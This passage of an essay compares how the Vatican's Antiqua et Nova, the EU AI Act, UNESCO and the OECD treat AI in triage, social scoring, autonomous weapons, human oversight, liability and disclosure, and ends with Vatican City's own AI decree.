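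The Note requires more. A place in the queue is not strictly a treatment, but in an emergency it can determine whether treatment comes in time, so paragraph 74 very likely applies. A nurse or doctor would then have to decide the order, using the ranking as advice. The Vatican also objects to AI that replaces the relationship between patients and those who care for them (par. 73). A patient who describes her pain to a screen and then waits alone for hours loses some of that relationship, even if her place in the queue is correct.

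The UNESCO Recommendation leads to much the same result, since a person should have the final word when the ranking may be a matter of life and death. Under the OECD Principles, the hospital should have some way to oversee the system and override a harmful ranking, but the Principles leave the details to the hospital and its government.

If the hospital has tuned the system to shorten the average wait, patients with quick, simple problems move up, and the 79-year-old, who has four other conditions and will take two hours, moves down. The Note rejects using AI to decide who receives treatment "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency" (par. 75). It adds, quoting Francis, that a good use of resources does not penalise "the most fragile". The secular texts have no rule aimed so directly at this choice. A lawyer could challenge the system for age discrimination, and the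 AI Act's duties on risk and data quality might expose the problem, but neither route treats ranking patients by efficiency as wrong in itself.

The word "predominantly" still leaves hospitals room to consider cost. The Note does not explain whether saving the most lives counts as a "metric of efficiency". After a train crash, for example, doctors may pass over a dying patient to save three others, which is efficient in one sense and which many people think right. A hospital that wanted to follow paragraph 75 would have to settle this question itself before configuring the software.

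### Social scoring

Some uses of AI are objectionable even with a person in charge. Social scoring is the clearest case on which the Vatican, UNESCO and the EU all take a position, but they object to different aspects of it.

The AI Act's ban covers systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, as when a bank marks someone down for what they post online. The ban also applies if the score leads to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that applying the Act's prohibitions takes a case-by-case assessment, and words like "disproportionate" make that unavoidable.

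UNESCO states, without any such conditions, that AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" (par. 26). UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) reported this as an explicit ban, which fairly describes the wording, but the ban is not legally binding.

The Note's language is softer than either. Again quoting Francis, it advises people to be "cautious about delegating judgments to algorithms" that draw on someone's past behaviour (par. 94). But its reason is broader. Algorithms must not exclude "compassion, mercy, forgiveness", or the hope that people can change, and even a score that is accurate, proportionate and confined to its proper setting might do that.

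Credit scoring shows how the AI Act and the Note differ. A man defaulted on two loans in his twenties and is now thirty-five with a steady job. A bank's system correctly predicts a higher risk from the old defaults and refuses him a mortgage. The AI Act permits this ordinary kind of credit assessment as a high-risk use. By the Note's standard the refusal is questionable, because a person's past "should not be used to deny him or her the opportunity to change".

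Banks can reasonably reply that ignoring past defaults would make loans more expensive for everyone else, including other poor borrowers. Mercy is also hard to legislate, because forgiveness that borrowers can demand starts to look like an entitlement. But some laws approximate it, for instance by requiring lenders to delete records of defaults after some years. Such a rule would address much of the Note's concern without requiring loan officers to be merciful.

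### Autonomous weapons

The Note's firmest demand concerns lethal autonomous weapons, for which the AI Act has no rule. The Note describes them as able to identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. It repeats Francis's call to reconsider their development and prohibit their use, starting with a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control" (par. 100).

Antiqua et Nova gives two kinds of reason against autonomous weapons. The first concerns consequences. Remote warfare has already dulled people's sense of the destruction it causes, and autonomous weapons make war easier to start and could set off an arms race (par. 99). These predictions fit some weapons better than others. The second is that a machine lacks the human capacity for moral judgement, which would count against even a very precise weapon.

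A defender of such weapons might answer that frightened, exhausted soldiers often judge badly, and that a machine could kill fewer civilians. The Vatican's position implies that a lower error rate would not make the machine's choice a moral one. That position is consistent, but more people could die as a result, and the Note does not discuss whether that would be justified.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this year's amendments kept the Act's military exclusion. The exclusion covers only systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to a security firm, the Act still applies to the civilian version.

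The exclusion is weak evidence of indifference, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Corrêa and colleagues mention that the European Parliament adopted a report in 2021 insisting that people keep meaningful control over AI-enabled weapons, but the report did not bind governments.

UNESCO's rule on life and death would cover autonomous weapons if read alone, but the Recommendation addresses only matters within UNESCO's mandate (par. 1) and only encourages "the peaceful use of AI systems" (par. 5). The OECD Principles have no provision on weapons.

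### Do human overseers catch the machine's mistakes?

All four texts assume that a person who can correct a machine will do so often enough to matter. The evidence is discouraging.

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues tested the assumption in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 46%.

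This was a small experiment with an artificially high error rate, and radiologists may take more care with real patients. Experience clearly helped, which supports the AI Act's requirement that overseers be competent. But even the experts missed more than half of the errors in their own specialty with the image in front of them, and a triage nurse with forty patients has less time and less information.

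Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reached a similar conclusion about government. In 2022 he reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of public-sector algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide that oversight, and that the promise of it can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposed that agencies first present evidence that their form of oversight works and then submit the system to democratic review.

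The AI Act does not go that far. According to Corrêa and colleagues, people hope human oversight will reduce biased or mistaken results, provide someone to hold accountable, and bring some empathy for individual circumstances. They conclude that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice. Their reasons include how it divides duties between providers and deployers, its lack of provisions on oversight by organisations, and its failure to specify how long oversight should last. They also warn that a clear explanation may lead an overseer to trust the system too much.

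*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines the division of duties more closely. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias also comes from the system's design and the setting in which people use it. In the hospital example, the provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides whether one nurse or three will read it. Even a nurse who knows that people over-trust machines can still over-trust this one.

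Regulators will also struggle to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An inspector can confirm that an override button exists, but to test whether staff press it when they should, the hospital would have to insert known errors into the system's output and count how many the staff catch, much as Dratsch did.

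### Does the same evidence weaken the Note?

If doctors mostly approve what the screen recommends, the machine is in effect making the decision. This weakens the Note as practical guidance, perhaps more than it weakens the AI Act, because the Note puts more weight on the human decision. The Note addresses part of the danger by telling users not to become "overly dependent" on AI (par. 46), but it gives hospitals no advice on staffing, training or testing that would prevent this.

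The Vatican's best reply is that paragraph 74 describes a duty, which still holds when people fail to perform it. The paragraph requires medical staff to use "all their skill and intelligence", so a doctor who signs off a recommendation without thinking has broken the rule. On this view, the evidence is a reason to change how hospitals work. Doctors could, for example, record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

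Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it never relied on the overseer alone. Under Article 14, oversight deals in particular with risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and risk management. Griesel and Matschak note that the EU's expert group on AI had already thought intensive testing might make up for weaker supervision. For example, a well-tested triage system supervised by a distracted nurse might be safer than a poor system supervised by an attentive nurse.

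The two replies would lead to different rules if a system ever did better alone than with a doctor correcting it. The AI Act could adapt fairly easily, because it values oversight as a way to reduce risk and lets the degree of oversight vary. The Vatican would still require a human decision. A doctor could meet that requirement by choosing, after real thought, to follow the machine, and patients would then lose little. But if following the machine were nearly always right, doctors would struggle to keep giving it real thought over hundreds of cases, and each time a doctor wrongly overruled the machine, a patient would be worse off. The Note would have to justify accepting that harm in order to have a person decide, and it does not yet attempt to do so.

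## Who must answer for what an AI system does, and what must be disclosed?

All four documents hold people and organisations, not the AI system itself, responsible for what the system does. The AI Act assigns duties to defined roles and sets fines for companies that neglect them. Antiqua et Nova spreads responsibility across everyone involved and relies on conscience and on laws that others must write. On disclosure, the Vatican is stricter than the EU about AI systems being presented as people, but it gives people no right to know why a system's output counted against them.

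### The Note's chain of responsibility

Paragraph 44 of the Note says that deep neural networks can solve hard problems in ways people struggle to follow, which makes it hard to tell who is at fault when a result is bad. The damage may also appear only years later. The Vatican concludes that the human decision-makers must bear ultimate responsibility for a decision made with AI, and that someone must be accountable at each stage.

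In paragraph 46, *Antiqua et Nova* places responsibility first on those who develop, produce, manage and oversee an AI system, with users sharing it. It holds that people who follow a system's results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". It also calls for regulation to hold all legal entities accountable for their use of AI "and all its consequences". This is broader than most liability law, which usually covers only harm that the defendant caused and could have foreseen.

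The Note doesn't explain how to divide responsibility among these people. Suppose a bank clerk must process sixty loan applications a day with a scoring tool that her employer chose. If she follows its results, paragraph 46 makes her responsible for power she delegated, although the bank did the delegating. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a system she barely controls. The Note recognises that AI can erode workers' sense of agency (par. 67), which would lessen the clerk's share of responsibility, but it doesn't make that connection.

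### Duties, records and fines

The AI Act avoids much of this difficulty by assigning duties to roles. The provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system, keep technical documentation for ten years and check the system against the Act's requirements before selling it. It must also sign a declaration taking responsibility for compliance and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer, which is the bank and not the clerk personally, must oversee the system, keep its logs and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

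A bank that buys a credit-scoring system takes on the provider's duties if it sells or uses the system under its own name, or substantially modifies it. This stops a company from altering a system and then blaming the original developer for the result.

Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify which groups the system could harm and what they will do if the harm occurs. A private employer that sorts job applications with AI has no such duty, though being turned down for a job may harm someone as much as being refused a loan.

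The fines described earlier go to public authorities. A person harmed by an AI system can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the AI Act gives that person no right to compensation.

The UNESCO Recommendation asks states to ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities" (par. 35). The word "existing" excludes a new legal status for machines, such as the "electronic persons" status that the European Parliament suggested considering in 2017 for the most sophisticated robots. With such a status, a company could leave liability with a machine that owns nothing. UNESCO's member states rejected the idea and agreed that AI systems should not have legal personality (par. 68).

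The OECD's fifth principle makes AI actors accountable according to their role, the context and their ability to act. They should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later analyse an output, and should manage risk throughout a system's life. Traceability would help an investigator, but the principle doesn't settle who pays for any harm.

### Moral blame and legal liability

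Moral blame and legal liability can each exist without the other. A company may owe compensation for a defective product even though no engineer or manager did anything wrong. The Note doesn't clearly explain this case, because it attributes full moral causality only to "personal agents" (paragraph 44) but also calls for legal entities to be held accountable (paragraph 46). These positions are consistent if legal accountability is a practical arrangement for repairing harm and does not depend on guilt. Catholic readers have no obvious reason to reject that view, but the Note doesn't state it.

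The opposite case is a man who makes a fake video of a former colleague and posts it on social media. If he does this in a personal capacity rather than for work, he has no labelling duty under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The provider of the software must still mark the output, and national criminal or privacy law may apply to him. By the Vatican's standard he is plainly to blame, since such images leave "real wounds" in people's dignity (par. 87).

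EU rules on compensation for AI harm are about to change, though less than the Commission planned. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by someone's fault. Under the directive, courts could have ordered AI companies to produce evidence and, in some conditions, would have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*).

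The main new law is a revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products placed on the market after 8 December that year, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. AI products already on sale generally stay under the 1985 rules.

Under the new directive, manufacturers of defective software and AI are liable whether or not they were at fault, and claimants can recover for psychological harm, as the law blog Inside Privacy explains. The directive also addresses the opacity that worries the Vatican, so a claimant who can't tell how a neural network works may still win. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions that a product was defective or caused the damage.

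The directive does not compensate for discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so someone refused a job or a loan by a biased system must rely on national liability law, anti-discrimination law or data protection law. National law also mostly governs claims against a deployer who used a sound product carelessly. The withdrawn directive would have made these claims, among others, easier.

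### The power of a few companies

The Vatican worries that "a few powerful companies" control the main applications of AI (par. 53). It adds that no individual can fully oversee the datasets involved, and that this lack of clear accountability could let companies manipulate consumers or public opinion for their own gain. It also says that large AI companies might keep most of the value their systems create while the businesses that use those systems gain little (par. 64).

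Paragraph 53 of the Note treats vast datasets and concentrated power together, but they need different remedies. Vast datasets do not by themselves let a company escape accountability, just as regulators can hold a large bank to account even though nobody there understands every transaction. Concentrated power is harder to address through accountability rules, because a dominant company can document its systems perfectly, pay its fines and remain dominant. The rules may even help it, since it can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a small competitor.

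The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but it does not limit how much of the market they hold. In the EU, that task belongs mainly to competition law and the Digital Markets Act. In its Recommendation's chapter on the economy, UNESCO asks states to prevent abuse of dominant market positions in AI, and the OECD asks governments to encourage competition. The Note identifies the problem of concentrated market power but does not propose a remedy.

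### Three kinds of disclosure

The definition of transparency in recital 27 of the AI Act, quoted in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), covers several different duties. A person may want to know whether AI is in use, how the system works, or why it produced a particular result. The four documents give these questions unequal attention.

| What people learn | The Note | AI Act | UNESCO Recommendation | OECD Principles |
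|---|---|---|---|---|
| That AI is in use | Never misrepresent AI as a person (par. 62); use it openly in education (par. 84) | Disclosure for chatbots, deepfakes and some published text (Article 50) | Tell users when a product or service relies on AI | Make people aware they are dealing with AI, including at work |
| How the system works | Algorithms should be "transparent in their operation" (par. 46); regulators should watch surveillance (par. 93) | Instructions for deployers of high-risk systems (Article 13) | Information suited to whoever receives it | General understanding of capabilities and limits |
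| Why it gave a result | No specific rule | Explanation of certain decisions (Article 86) | Access to reasons, and to staff who can correct the decision | Information that lets people challenge the result |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, and the European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI undercover agent. *Antiqua et Nova* makes no such exception, stating that misrepresenting AI as a person "should always be avoided" (par. 62). Read literally, that rules out a police chatbot that poses as a child to catch abusers. Many people would think this deception justified, but the Note does not discuss the case.

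The AI Act also requires deployers to label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can print an article drafted by AI without a label, as long as an editor has checked the substance and the publisher takes responsibility for it. A spell-check is not enough, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

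The Commission's guidelines say that an AI agent, which carries out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This is close to the Vatican's concern with delegated power, because someone who receives a bad offer from an agent needs to know who is answerable for it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 requires.

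Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers, not the public, instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and the measures for human oversight. A hospital or bank needs these instructions to interpret the system's output. The provider gives the more detailed technical file to the authorities on request. Paragraph 46 of the Note calls for transparent algorithms but doesn't specify who should be able to understand them, though a patient, a nurse and an inspector would each need a different document.

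Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a refused borrower might learn that the system's credit score decided the matter and that two old defaults counted most.

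The right does not cover high-risk systems that fall only under the product-safety rules, which would exclude many medical devices, or systems used in critical infrastructure. A deployer also has to explain a system that another company built, so if the instructions supplied under Article 13 are poor, the explanation under Article 86 is likely to be poor too. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the right, and its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An accurate account of the system's "role" could still be too vague for that.

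The UNESCO Recommendation goes further on paper. It says people should be able to obtain the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and take their case to a staff member who can review and correct it. The Vatican Note asks for nothing comparable, which is surprising given its premise that a person is always more than their data. That premise would seem to entitle someone refused a loan to reasons and a hearing. Such a right would fit easily within paragraph 94, on judging people by algorithm.

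### A companion chatbot

A retired widower talks every evening to a companion app with a woman's name and a warm, patient manner. He knows it is software. After a few months he stops going to his weekly card game because the app is easier company.

The app's provider must tell him that he is dealing with AI no later than his first conversation with the app. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". One clear notice satisfies Article 50 of the AI Act for most chatbots, but the Commission considers that AI companions are likely to need periodic reminders, because users may become emotionally attached or dependent. The app must also answer honestly if he asks what it is. A provider that does all this has met the Act's specific duty to tell him he is dealing with AI.

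The Vatican would still object. Paragraph 63 of the Note warns that people who turn to technology in place of God and other people risk exchanging real relationships for "a lifeless image". The objection is to what the app replaces rather than to deception, so more reminders wouldn't answer it. The same paragraph welcomes AI that helps people form genuine connections, so an app that encouraged the widower to go back to his card game might be acceptable.

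The UNESCO Recommendation comes closer to this concern than the EU AI Act does. Under its chapter on health, states should ensure that people can tell a living being from an AI system that imitates one, can refuse the interaction and can ask for a human instead. States should also promote research on how long-term use of AI affects people, and raise public awareness of the habit of treating machines as human, which the Note criticises in paragraphs 59 and 60. The OECD Principles require only that people know they are dealing with AI.

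The Commission's guidelines stress that meeting Article 50 does not make a system lawful. If the app exploited the man's age to keep him paying and caused significant harm, it could fall under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. If a defect in a newly marketed version caused a recognised psychiatric illness, he might claim under the new product liability rules. Neither rule would apply if the only harm were that he drifted away from his friends.

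A defender of the app could reply that adults may choose their own company, and that someone who is housebound may otherwise have no one to talk to. This is a strong argument against a ban, but the Note doesn't propose one. It is a weaker argument against paragraph 63 as moral advice, because the paragraph ends by calling on people to console "those in sorrow". Read that way, it places much of the responsibility on the widower's family, neighbours and parish, whom chatbot regulation would not cover.

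### Can a document without penalties make a difference?

An obvious criticism of the Note is that a company can ignore it without penalty. The Vatican partly anticipates this by leaving enforcement to others. It asks for regulation of legal entities (par. 46), careful oversight of deceptive uses (par. 62) and regulators who monitor surveillance (par. 93). A moral text can influence what voters and legislators demand, but this answers the criticism only if states act, and the Note gives them few details to put into law.

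The Church can make binding rules in the one state it governs, Vatican City. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State issued its *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) by Decree DCCII of 16 December 2024. These guidelines took effect on 1 January 2025, four weeks before the Note appeared. Vatican City State described them as the first AI rules of its Governorate, the body that runs the territory. They bind its departments, courts, staff and contractors. Catholic World Report's *A look at Vatican City's new artificial intelligence law* (2025) notes that they do not apply to the whole Roman Curia, the Church's central administration. The two departments that issued the Note therefore fall outside them.

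Several provisions turn ideas like the Note's into rules:

- The person who uses AI in an administrative procedure remains solely responsible for the resulting act (Article 10).
- Only a judge may interpret the law, weigh evidence and decide a case (Article 12).
- The health service must tell patients about the AI systems it uses (Article 6).
- AI-generated text, images and music must carry the label "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI (Article 7).

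The labelling rule has no exception for text that an editor has reviewed, which makes it stricter than the AI Act's. The decree also bans subliminal manipulation that could cause physical or psychological harm, and systems that exclude people with disabilities. To protect the institution, it bars anyone it covers from using AI for purposes that conflict with the pope's mission or the integrity of the Church, and it forbids AI-generated content that harms the Church's prestige. A secular government that protected its own reputation this way would face questions about free expression.

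The decree's definition of an AI system is nearly the same as the AI Act's, so Vatican law now includes wording that OECD governments first agreed on.

The decree's enforcement provisions are limited. It sets no fines and leaves the detail to implementing laws, which were due within twelve months. A five-member commission drafts those laws, gives opinions on proposed uses of AI and reports every six months on AI's impact. Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the Governorate's president, Sister Raffaella Petrini, has named the members, all officials from the Governorate's legal, computing and security offices.

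Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, calls for robust legal frameworks and independent oversight of AI. Vatican City's commission consists of officials who supervise their own employer, so it is not independent in any usual sense. Vatican City would have to change this arrangement to meet the pope's standard.

An encyclical can't impose fines on a company either. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII defended workers' associations and asked states to protect labourers. It had no penalties, but Catholic parties and trade unions later pressed for such protections in law. That precedent suggests how a papal text can have practical effects, though they may take decades.

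The European Commission publicly agreed with Leo's call for strong rules while the European Parliament was voting to postpone some of the AI Act's duties, a delay the Commission had proposed. The two positions are compatible if the extra time produces workable standards and supervisors who are ready to enforce them. Companies and the public will be able to judge that once the postponed duties begin.
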